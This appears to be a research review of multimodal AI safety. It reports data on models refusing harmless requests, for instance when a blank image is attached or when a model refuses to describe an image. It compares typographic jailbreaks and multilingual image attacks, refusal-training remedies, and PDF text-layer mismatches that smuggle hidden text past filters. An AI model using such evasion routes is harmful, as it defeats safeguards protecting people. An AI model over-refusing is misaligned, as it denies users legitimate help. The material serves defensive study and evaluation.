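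A model that misreads an image can look safer or less safe depending on how the judge sorts replies. The Cisco judge labelled each attack a success or a failure, so a confused reply counted as a failed attack and made the model look safer. Li and colleagues used a judge that labelled each reply a refusal or compliance, so a model that misread the image and talked about something else would count as complying and look less safe. Azulay and colleagues gave misunderstandings their own category. They saw enough of them to warn that some attacks may fail because of limited visual reasoning and could succeed more often as models improve.

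Legibility also bears on the most striking statistic in the Cisco paper. The researchers used two embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, to measure how closely each picture matched the typed version of its prompt. With $u$ as the embedding of the picture and $v$ as the embedding of the text, the distance is

$$d = \left\lVert \frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert} - \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

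A smaller distance means that the embedding model represents the picture and the text as more alike. Across the font sizes, attack success tended to fall as average distance grew, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 depending on the embedding model and the model under test (−1 would be a perfectly straight-line decline). Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the distance could help predict which images will succeed.

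Each correlation uses only twelve points, one average per font size, and the two smallest sizes strongly influence the result. At those sizes the letters are hardest to read, the distances are greatest and success is lowest. Without them, the published averages give correlations between −0.59 and +0.80. For Claude with JinaCLIP the sign reverses, and greater distance goes with more success among the ten larger sizes. The distance seems to separate unreadable pictures from readable ones, but there is little evidence that it predicts much among the readable ones. It also can't show whether a model would refuse a request it has read.

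The low rates of GPT-4o and Claude at the larger sizes are more likely due to refusal than to poor legibility. Their rates stopped rising as the letters grew, which suggests that the models could already read the text. GPT-4o also answered 38.4% of the TAP prompts from images, so it could read at least those. However, a judge with only two categories can't confirm that refusal was the cause.

### Attaching any image at all

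A typographic request, which is written as text inside an image, differs from a typed one both in where the words appear and in having an attachment. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the attachment alone. They typed every request in full and sent it once by itself and once with a blank white image, using the same image file for every request.

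The blank image made several models refuse far more often. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini, and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The image had almost no effect on requests about neutral subjects for three of the four models. An irrelevant attachment may therefore cause a model to refuse a sensitive but legitimate question.

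Zhang and colleagues then looked for simpler explanations. Even when told to disregard the image, the three affected models still refused much more than without it. The image raised false refusals by 28 to 32 points on Qwen3-VL-8B, which they ran on their own machines with no filter, so a company's moderation system can't explain the result for that model. To test whether the model was reacting to length, they padded its typed requests with filler to match the image's token count. Refusals stayed at or below the original 54%, whereas the largest blank image raised them to 86%. Three other open models showed no increase in refusals with the image.

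The blank image also reduced harmful answers, by 5 to 18 points on a set of harmful requests. Some of the lower success of images in the Cisco test could therefore come from the attachment. The models and prompts differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but a tester can separate the two effects by adding a third condition, the typed request with a blank image:

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{image}} = \big(\text{ASR}_{\text{text+blank}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{text}}\big) + \big(\text{ASR}_{\text{image}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{text+blank}}\big).$$

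The first bracket is the effect of attaching a picture, and the second is the effect of moving the request into it. A gap near zero, like Qwen3-VL-4B's in the Cisco test, could mean that neither change matters, or that the two effects cancel out because the model becomes more cautious when a picture is attached and less cautious when the request is inside it.

Li and colleagues tested ten open models on 472 harmful requests under all three conditions. They used no jailbreak wording and reported refusal rates, so a lower figure is worse.

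| Model | Typed request | Typed request and blank image | Request as text in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 90.9% | 87.1% |
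| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 61.7% |

Eight of the ten models refused less often when the request was in the image. The drop was under five points for five of them and between 12 and 18 points for the other three. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose by 10 points when the testers attached a blank image, then fell by 23 when they moved the request into the picture. Without the blank-image test, comparing typed text with images would show a drop of only 13 points.

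The testers paired each image with a neutral typed question asking for steps, so some of the change could come from that wording. The judge may also have counted misreadings as compliance. Even so, these figures suggest that plain requests often get past safeguards slightly more easily as images than as text, and much more easily on a few models.

### Plain requests in seven languages

Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, also used plain requests but varied the language. They drew three samples of 140 English prompts each from a public dataset, split equally among seven categories of harm, and machine-translated them into six other languages. Each prompt went to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2-VL-72B both as typed text and as an image showing the prompt on one line, with no typed text. GPT-4o judged separately whether each reply was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

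The table gives the attack success rate for typed text followed by the rate for images.

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| French | 1% → 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 7% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 4% → 19% | 2% → 22% |
| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 5% → 22% | 9% → 29% |
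| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 3% → 6% | 5% → 16% |

Images had the higher rate in 19 of the 21 combinations. The gaps were small in English, and on Llama 4 Scout the image rate was seven points lower, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the difference. In Slovenian, the gap was between 17 and 20 points on every model. In Valencian, a variety of Catalan, it was 31 points on GPT-4.1 mini, the largest in the study, but only 3 points on Llama.

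Since the judge recorded refusals as well as harmful answers, the data also show that misreading isn't the main reason for the change. GPT-4.1 mini refused 83% of typed Valencian requests but only 51% of those in images, a fall of 32 points, while harmful answers rose by 31. If misreading had caused most of the lost refusals, harmful answers would have risen much less. The same model showed a similar pattern in Czech, where refusals fell by 14 points and harmful answers rose by 14.

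Derner and Batistič also repeated the test with a jailbreak in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The jailbreak raised the success rate for typed text in most cases, but its effect on images was less consistent. On GPT-4.1 mini it usually lowered the success rate for images, for example from 32% to 21% in Valencian. A jailbreak that works on typed requests may therefore have no effect on requests in images, or make them less successful.

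Translation is a weaker point because the researchers checked only some of the machine translations, and a clumsy sentence may be harder to recognise as harmful. But both formats used the same translation, so bad wording can explain the gap between them only if it affects images more than typed text. The researchers ran all the tests on one day in June 2025 through commercial interfaces, where a provider's filters may have contributed to the refusals.

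This result and the Cisco study's can both be true of the same model, though they seem to conflict, because the two studies measure different things. The English typed requests here succeeded only 1% to 11% of the time, so moving them into images could not lower the rate by much. The typed prompts in the Cisco test were jailbreaks that succeeded 36% to 85% of the time, which left room for a large drop. Cisco also counted any useful fragment of information as a success, which raises rates in both formats. Using an image may make a jailbreak written for typed text less effective, but slightly raise the success rate of a plain request that the model would nearly always refuse if typed.

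### Human ratings of harm

The tests above relied on language models as judges. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, used human judges. Twenty-six red teamers at the data company Appen wrote 363 prompts that combined text with an image and 363 text-only counterparts. The prompts covered illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Seventeen annotators then rated the replies of four models from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had produced a reply or whether the prompt had included an image.

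| Model | Typed prompts | Prompts with an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14% | 7% |
| Pixtral 12B | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 45% |

GPT-4o again gave fewer harmful answers when the prompt included an image, as in the Cisco test, even though this test used different prompts and human judges. Qwen VL Plus's rate of harmful answers was 13 percentage points higher with an image. The averages across the four models, 35% for typed prompts and 31% for prompts with an image, don't show this difference between models.

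Ford and colleagues define attack success as the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, but their figures match the share of individual ratings above 1 ("not at all harmful"). For GPT-4o with images, 5,428 of the 5,926 ratings were 1, and the remaining 8.4% is the reported success rate. A single annotator's rating of "mildly harmful" therefore counts toward the success rate even if everyone else rated the reply harmless.

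The pattern holds under a stricter threshold that counts only ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse. GPT-4o's rate is then about 24% for typed prompts and 6% with images, and Qwen VL Plus's is about 26% and 36%. The annotators mostly agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 overall (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Alpha was only 0.53 for Claude, where more than half of the disagreements were about whether a harmless reply was a flat refusal.

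The study is only indirect evidence about harmful requests written inside images. Some of the prompts put harmful text in the image, but others used typed harmful text with an innocent picture, or a harmful picture with an innocent caption. The published rates combine all three types, including the one in which an input filter would receive the harmful words as typed text. The red teamers could also revise a prompt after a refusal and try again, so if they revised one format more than the other, the comparison would favour that format. The paired prompts also did not always contain the same information. When an image showed a role-play scene, for example, the typed version included only the dialogue.

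## Training refusals that hold across formats

Ideally, refusal training would teach a model to decline a harmful request based on its content, whether the user types it or uploads a picture of it. Developers commonly train a text model to handle images after it has already had refusal training. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* that this later training weakens refusals even of typed requests.

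Researchers sent the same typed questions to several text models and to the vision-language models built on them. The text model Vicuna-7B answered 9.5% of the 200 harmful questions in the XSTest test set, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model built on it, answered 26.5%. Harmful material in LLaVA's training data was part of the cause. An automatic classifier flagged 247 examples, and retraining without them lowered the rate to 22.5%. Most of the increase remained, either because the classifier missed some harmful examples or because training on harmless image data also weakens refusals.

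### Refusal examples that contain images

The most direct remedy is to add images to the refusal training. Zong and colleagues built a training set called VLGuard from 2,000 images, about half of them harmful. Each harmful image comes with one question and an answer that explains the harm. Each harmless image comes with a harmless question that the model should answer and a harmful one that it should decline, so the model can't learn the right response from the picture alone.

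The researchers either mixed VLGuard into LLaVA's original training data, where it made up 0.3% of the total, or trained the finished model on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples. The second method took less than an hour on two graphics processors. The table shows its results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, along with two variations. FigStep is the set of typographic requests from Gong and colleagues.

| Added training | FigStep requests answered | Harmful questions about harmless images answered | Harmful images answered | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
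|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 8.8% |
| VLGuard and ordinary examples | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 19.2% |
| VLGuard alone | — | 0.5% | 0.0% | 58.4% |
| Text-only safety data and ordinary examples | 87.0% | 85.1% | 56.6% | — |

The fall from 90.4% to zero on FigStep is impressive because VLGuard was not built from FigStep's images. But the harmless questions in the evaluation were either typed or about ordinary pictures, memes and advertisements. None was laid out like a FigStep request, so the model may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a page of instructions.

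Without the ordinary examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless XSTest questions. Even with them, false refusals roughly doubled, although Vicuna, the underlying text model, had refused 26% of the same questions.

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) retested models trained on VLGuard and found that much of the improvement depended on superficial wording. In the training data, questions that opened with certain words were mostly answered, and questions that opened with certain others were mostly refused. The models had learned these associations, so rewording a question without changing its meaning could change whether they answered it. On harmless VLGuard questions, changing the opening raised one model's refusal rate from 4.5% to 91.8%. VLGuard's pairing of questions had stopped the model from relying on the picture alone, but it could still rely on the opening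 words.

Chen and colleagues tried machine unlearning instead, which trains a model to lose harmful knowledge without showing it example refusals. One version, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of harmful examples towards a random pattern while ordinary training preserves its other abilities. Harmful answers on VLGuard fell from 64.3% to 1.3%. But the model rarely refused, and gave irrelevant replies to 94% of the harmful requests, which is safe but would confuse a user.

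More recent work supports adding examples in the format where refusals fail. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, compared 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. One version asked for a written answer, and the other asked the model to mark a point or box on the image. Averaged over five models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for the marking requests, depending on the subject. Safety instructions in the system prompt didn't close the gap. The researchers then trained two models on ordinary marking tasks, harmless requests and refusals of harmful marking requests. Refusals of harmful marking requests rose by 64 to 85 points even on a test set from a subject area excluded from training, and false refusals stayed limited. Refusal training may therefore need to cover the form of the answer as well as the form of the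 request.

### Preference training on images and text

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same question and trains it to favour the better one. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 100,788 examples, each with an image, a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Twelve models supplied the answers. GPT-4V judged each pair for harmlessness and helpfulness twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time.

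They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in two ways. One was PPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards answers according to a score. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate score. For image $I$, question $x$, chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid I,x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid I,x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid I,x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid I,x)}\right]\right),$$

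where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds. The loss falls when the model makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In both methods the team left the image encoder unchanged and trained the connector and the language model.

The team tested the models on typed requests and on several kinds of image, including typographic ones, and reports that both versions were safer than the original LLaVA and the other open models it tried. An automatic classifier rated 11.7% of the chosen answers in the training data unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. This is a weakness because a preference pair only shows which answer is better, so when both are harmful, training still pushes the model towards one of them.

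Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer-wise Alignment* that models became less safe when the language model received features from a different stage of the image encoder than in training, even though the images were harmless. Reinforcement learning on those features reduced the problem. An ordinary upload doesn't change the encoder, but a developer who modifies it for speed should retest refusals.

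### Safety components on the visual side

Developers can also add parts to the model that detect harmful content in images. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, added three to LLaVA-1.5-7B. A second connector extracts features related to risk, trainable tokens pass this information to the language model, and a classifier predicts the type and severity of the harm. The researchers first trained only these parts, then froze them and trained the language model to use their signals. When a user sends an image, the classifier's output determines what safety information the system adds to the prompt. A company could therefore apply different rules to adults and children without retraining the model.

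The average score on RTVLM, a red-teaming benchmark graded by GPT-4, rose from 6.39 to 8.26, above GPT-4V's 7.92. But the benchmark covers much more than refusals. Some of the largest gains were on misleading pictures (4.54 to 8.35) and questions about celebrities (4.38 to 8.90), while the jailbreak score rose from 7.14 to 9.50. The classifier identified the type of harm correctly 94% of the time on average across the test sets. These are strong results for 2024, but the RTVLM average is weak evidence of how the model would handle a harmful sentence in a screenshot.

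### Text-only training

In 2024, text-only refusal training mostly didn't carry over to images. This matters to developers because safety data with images is harder to collect than text. Text-only safety data cut LLaVA's harmful answers to plain typed requests from 6.5% to zero but barely changed its answers to typographic requests (see the last row of the VLGuard table). *MSR-Align* (2025) likewise concludes that text-only methods do not generalise well to vision-language models. It reports that training on examples that reason about the image and the safety policy before answering improved safety without harming general reasoning.

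Newer models give more reason for optimism. Li and colleagues' finding that words in an image reactivate refusal neurons found with typed requests suggests that some text training does transfer. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found a similar overlap for harmful pictures. They averaged a model's internal activations over typed requests that it refused, and subtracted the average over requests that it accepted. The result, scaled to length one, is a "refusal direction" $\hat d$. They then changed the activation $h$ for an image to

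$$h' = h + \alpha\,\langle h, \hat d\rangle\,\hat d,$$

where $\langle h, \hat d\rangle$ measures how far the activation already points towards refusal and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. This happens while the model runs and requires no further training.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5-8B, the push usually made the models refuse harmful images more often than harmless ones. It also caused many false refusals, and at one layer of Gemma it made the model refuse 96.4% of harmless images. The activations for all kinds of images pointed towards refusal, which hid the difference between harmful and harmless ones. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this shared component from pictures of random colours and subtracted it, which separated the two groups much better. With further adjustments, their method raised refusals on a video jailbreak test by 59.4 points on Qwen3-VL while preserving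 performance on ordinary tasks.

This shared component could help explain why a blank image makes some models refuse more, but the results only partly fit that explanation. Gemma leaned most strongly towards refusal, yet in the blank-image study by Zhang and colleagues, attaching the image raised a larger Gemma 3 model's refusal rate by only 7 points.

The older and newer results may be consistent. D'Incà and colleagues amplified a signal that was too weak to cause reliable refusals by itself, which doesn't show that text-only training is enough. Newer models may also have had more safety training with images, so their better refusals can't be credited to text-only training alone.

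### Refusing more images of every kind

A model can refuse more harmful requests without getting any better at recognising harm. Suppose a test has 100 harmful images and 100 harmless twins, which have the same layout and differ only in the written request. Before training, the model refuses 60 harmful images and 2 twins. After training, it refuses 80 harmful images and 51 twins. A tester who ran only the harmful images would see a clear improvement and miss the 49 additional refusals of harmless requests.

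The raw increases, 20 and 49, are hard to compare because the model started with far more room to refuse the twins. A better measure is the share of previously answered requests that the model now refuses. If $r$ is the refusal rate before training and $r'$ the rate after, this share is

$$q = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

For the harmful images, $q = 20/40 = 50\%$, and for the twins, $q = 49/98 = 50\%$. Training has made the model refuse half of what it used to answer, whether or not the content is harmful. If it had refused only 3 twins after training, $q$ for the twins would be about 1%, and the extra refusals would mostly be of harmful images.

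Something close to this happened to LLaVA-1.5-7B after VLGuard training, according to Chen and colleagues' published figures. The last two columns below apply the same calculation, with the fall in harmful answers as the measure for harmful requests.

| Test set | Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers lost | Harmless answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | VLGuard, mixed | 64.3% → 0.2% | 0.4% → 4.5% | 99.6% | 4.1% |
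| SPA-VL | VLGuard, mixed | 46.4% → 14.3% | 14.7% → 68.7% | 69.1% | 63.3% |
| SPA-VL | RMU unlearning | 46.4% → 17.7% | 14.7% → 18.1% | 61.8% | 4.0% |

The model separated harmful from harmless questions very well when they resembled its training data. On the unfamiliar SPA-VL questions, its answers to harmless questions fell by nearly as large a share as its answers to harmful ones. These harmless questions do not exactly match the harmful ones, so some of the difference between the test sets may come from their subjects. Unlearning looks much better, but the refusal rate would not count any irrelevant replies to harmless questions. The model's accuracy on four general image-question tests fell by less than two points, so such replies are probably not widespread on ordinary questions.

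The blank-image study shows a similar drawback in newer models. Zhang and colleagues tested three generations of one open model family on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Attaching a blank image changed the refusal rate by 8 points in the oldest model, 1 in the next and 28 in the newest, and did not clearly reduce harmful answers in any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also refused 22 points more often with a black image than with a white one, which is hard to explain if the model is judging the request by its meaning.

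Whether extra caution is worthwhile depends on how many of the requests are harmful. If $\pi$ is that share, and $\Delta_b$ and $\Delta_h$ are the rise in false refusals and the fall in harmful answers, the caution breaks even when one harmful answer is

$$k^\star = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\Delta_b}{\Delta_h}$$

times as bad as one false refusal. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the blank image added 51 points of false refusals on sensitive requests and removed 18 points of harmful answers. If one sensitive request in ten is harmful, $k^\star$ is about 26. A company might accept that price for weapons questions but not for questions about privacy.

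### Harmful instructions with harmless twins

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) is a benchmark of this paired kind. It has 1,200 harmful instructions in 12 categories, each paired with a harmless version that keeps the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb becomes one about making a cake. All the instructions are rendered as images, and each image also appears in five altered versions, with changes such as a noisy background, a slight rotation or a translation into Chinese, for a total of 14,400 images.

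The typed prompt is always "Describe the image," so the user is not asking the model to carry out the instruction written in the image. The benchmark therefore tests whether the model can handle a harmless task involving harmful material. The ideal response is a safe completion, in which the model does the harmless part of a task and declines the rest. Here, the model should describe the image and warn about the harmful instruction. Ren and colleagues count a description without a warning as a direct answer.

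Language models judged the replies of 18 vision-language models. The refusal rate for harmful images includes safe completions, because the judges first classified those as indirect refusals. For the matching harmless images, every reply was either a refusal or a direct answer.

| Model | Twins: refused | Harmful: direct answer | Harmful: refused | Harmful: safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
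| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 97.2% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.0% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 29.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 0.2% | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 86.1% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 91.2% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.1% | 92.4% | 7.6% | 3.0% |
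| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.3% | 79.9% | 20.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 1.9% | 93.3% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 95.2% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.1% | 97.2% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4% | 58.8% | 41.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 29.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.1% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 1.0% | 93.0% | 7.0% | 0.4% |

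GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the harmful images and almost none of the twins, so it was reacting to the text. But it was refusing to describe a picture, which would frustrate a content moderator or a teacher. GPT-5-Nano refused far less often, and most of the replies that the judges first counted as refusals were safe completions. Only 1.6% of its replies were refusals without a description.

Only Llama 4 Scout refused many twins. Ren and colleagues attribute this mainly to confusion about which instruction to follow. The model responded to the sentence in the picture instead of describing it, and the judges counted that as a refusal. Its 12.7% refusal rate therefore mostly reflects failures to do the task, and retraining it to be less cautious probably wouldn't help.

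The direct answer rates don't measure attack success, because a model can give a direct answer by reporting that an image contains a question about bombs, without explaining how to build one. Plain OCR software scored 99% on the same measure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave direct answers to most of these images, but it refused most typographic requests in Li and colleagues' test, where the typed question asked for steps. Ren and colleagues interpret the measure inconsistently. They treat a high direct answer rate on harmful images as a sign that a model avoids false refusals, but conclude that direct answers risk leaking harmful content.

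The low safe completion rates are more informative, but they depend on the view that a description should always carry a warning. A warning makes sense for a message about suicide, but less so for a request to copy a film. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be out of date.

Small changes to the image affected some models considerably, which tests using only clean English images would have missed. A noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate on harmful images from 70% to 82%, and translating the instructions into Chinese cut GPT-5-Nano's direct answers from 86% to 62%.

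The twins are also easy, because replacing "bomb" with "cake" removes the alarming word along with the harm. They can expose a model that refuses every picture of text, but not one that refuses whenever the word "bomb" appears. They would also miss most of the false refusals that a blank image causes, since those occur mainly with sensitive requests. A test therefore needs some harmless requests that keep the sensitive words, such as a question about how to store a toxic chemical safely.

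## When the text extracted from a file differs from the page

Unlike the images in the tests above, a PDF can contain two versions of its text, the one a person reads on the page and the one software extracts from the file. If the versions differ, a filter that checks one and a model that processes the other can produce different results even when both work correctly. Scans and photographs cause a similar problem when software misreads them.

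### Two readings of one PDF

A program that extracts text from a PDF has to work out which letters the drawn shapes stand for, which pieces of text belong to the document, and what order a person would read them in. The file stores separate information for drawing the page and for extracting its text, so that people can search the document, copy from it or listen to it with a screen reader even when its fonts are unusual. Liu and Ming point out that the PDF standard, ISO 32000, does not require the drawn page and the extracted text to match. The standard predates the products that feed extracted text to language models, and in most earlier uses a mismatch caused little worse than a failed search.

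Mismatches can also be accidental. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* examines a 317-page report by a Canadian public inquiry. In about 175 places, the report's text layer has a lowercase v, i or x where the page has a capital, as in "COvID-19". It also runs some words together and shortens "hall" to "hal". Two extraction programs returned the same faults, so the errors were in the file. Programs that worked from the page images read "COVID" correctly. A screen reader would read the faulty text aloud, while a sighted reader would see nothing wrong on the page.

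Liu and Ming studied 25 ways in which the two readings can differ, in four families. The examples in this table are simplified illustrations.

| Family | Example of the effect | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | The page shows "approved", but the extracted text has "rejected" | 3 |
| Text hidden from the reader | The extracted text has a paragraph that the page does not show | 11 |
| Changed reading order | The page shows a table that people read across, but the extracted text runs down each column | 3 |
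| Wrongly decoded characters | The page shows a normal word, but the extracted text has other letters or symbols | 8 |

In 14 of the 25 cases, nothing on the page is hidden, so removing invisible text from uploads would not affect those cases.

Extraction can fail by adding content or by losing it. Let $V$ be the set of claims that a person can find on the page and $X$ the set of claims in the extracted text, counting only claims that would change the answer to the user's question. In Liu and Ming's terms, extraction is sound if it adds nothing and complete if it loses nothing:

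$$\text{sound: } X \subseteq V, \qquad \text{complete: } V \subseteq X.$$

Hidden text causes extraction to return words that are not visible on the page. Replaced text usually does the same and also causes extraction to miss words that are visible. As a result, the model can receive a request that nobody can see on the page, or a filter that checks only text can miss a visible request.

### How the study found its 25 cases

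Liu and Ming started from a machine-readable description of the PDF standard. They had a language model propose places where two programs might reasonably interpret the same file differently. To test these proposals, they ran 532 groups of test files through several open-source PDF programs.

In 154 of the groups, at least two programs drew visibly different pages or extracted different text. The extracted text differed in 72 of those. Many of the 72 were variations on the same problem, so the researchers merged them and built a one-page test file for each distinct problem. They kept a case only if the page looked the same in every program, the extracted text differed from the page, and a single cause explained the difference. This left 25 cases, and the researchers found no direct counterpart to 14 of them in earlier research on PDF attacks.

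The 25 cases are known problems, and Liu and Ming don't claim the list is complete. They chose cases where the two readings differ, so failing on 20 of them doesn't mean a program misreads 80% of ordinary PDFs. The study is much better evidence of where programs differ than of how often a typical upload would be misread.

The researchers then tested 16 programs and services that turn PDFs into page images or text. Ten do both, and for these the researchers compared the extracted text with the same program's drawing of the page, so a mismatch could not come from using a different viewer. The other six only supply text, so the researchers counted a case if the planted or garbled text appeared in the output.

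| Program | Output tested | Cases out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pdfium | Pages and text | 22 |
| PyPDF | Text | 20 |
| MuPDF | Pages and text | 19 |
| PDF Expert | Pages and text | 19 |
| PDFBox | Pages and text | 18 |
| Docling | Text | 18 |
| Poppler | Pages and text | 17 |
| PDFMiner | Text | 17 |
| Unstructured | Text | 17 |
| Foxit | Pages and text | 16 |
| PDF.js | Pages and text | 15 |
| Xpdf | Pages and text | 12 |
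| Ghostscript | Pages and text | 11 |
| OpenDataLoader | Text | 11 |
| LlamaParse | Text | 10 |
| Adobe Acrobat | Pages and text | 9 |

Hidden text got through most often. Across the ten programs that draw pages, it appeared in the extracted text in 84% of the combinations of program and case (92 of 110). The rate was 57% for replaced text, 47% for changed reading order and 44% for wrongly decoded characters.

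Adobe Acrobat's low total is partly misleading. In several of the cases with wrongly decoded characters, Acrobat failed to export the text, and Liu and Ming counted this as a failure of availability, not as disagreement. That is reasonable for a study of false content, but an empty result is also a problem for a filter that depends on extracted text, because the filter has nothing to check while the page remains readable.

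### What reached the models

A faulty extraction matters to an AI product only if the result reaches the model. To test whether it does, Liu and Ming built one-page documents around the 25 cases and sent them to seven commercial services through their official APIs, using models available in March 2026. In some documents, the extracted text contained a claim that was missing from the page, and they asked for a short summary. In others, the extracted text changed the answer to a factual question. For example, one page showed a review code, and the extracted version had extra characters at the end.

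Some cases suited both tasks, which gave 36 combinations of case and task. The researchers sent each combination to each service ten times, for a total of 2,520 calls. A summary counted as a success if it presented the planted claim as part of the document, but not if it only warned the user about hidden text. An answer counted as a success if it exactly matched the extracted version.

They scored a case as exposed if any of its calls succeeded. The totals ranged from 12 to 21.

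| Service | Exposed cases out of 25 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 |
| Qwen-Long | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 |

Rare accidents added little to the count of exposed cases, even though one success in ten calls was enough for a case to be counted. Of the 169 combinations of service, case and task with any success, 161 succeeded in at least eight of the ten calls. Most services passed a given discrepancy on to the model nearly every time or not at all, as one would expect if the cause is ordinary software rather than chance variation in the model's replies.

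The researchers also ran 1,260 independent control calls on documents with the same visible page and prompt, but without the discrepancy. None produced the planted claim or answer, so the true false-positive rate is probably below 0.24% per call (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Even at that rate, ten calls would produce at least one false success only about 2.4% of the time, so coincidence and guessing can't explain the results.

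Services with similar totals can have different weaknesses. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen-Long were both exposed to 17 cases, but Kimi blocked four of the 11 hidden-text cases, while Qwen-Long was exposed to all three changes in reading order. Ten of Gemini 3's 12 cases involved hidden text, and the paper is inconsistent on whether the other two included wrongly decoded characters. These totals are for the official APIs, and some totals changed when the researchers used a web chat, another cloud host or a different model version.

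The developers' guides don't cover which version a model follows when the text and the page image disagree, but these results offer some evidence. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs already supplied both in March 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received images of the correct page and still often answered from the extracted text. The page images may have been too coarse to help, since OpenAI's default for models of that generation is low detail. Either way, a developer can't assume that adding page images will correct faulty text.

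GPT-5.4's pipeline let the extracted version through in 21 of 25 files, but the planted strings were harmless claims, so this result doesn't show how often GPT-5.4 would fulfil a harmful request in such a file.

### Different verdicts on the same file

A filter has to check the version of the file that the model uses. The large APIs now give the model both the extracted text and the page images. If a harmful request appears in only one of them, a filter that checks just the other will miss it.

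| Where the request appears | Filter checks the text | Filter checks the page images | Filter checks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the page | Misses it | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Only in the extracted text | Can catch it | Misses it | Can catch it |

When the filter misses the request, refusal training is the main remaining protection before the model answers. Retraining the filter would not help, so the developer has to change the filter's input.

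If a file's characters are decoded wrongly, for example, a text filter receives a string of meaningless letters and has nothing to flag, while the model reads the sentence from the page image. The filter's log contains the same letters, so a developer who looks only at the log would find nothing suspicious.

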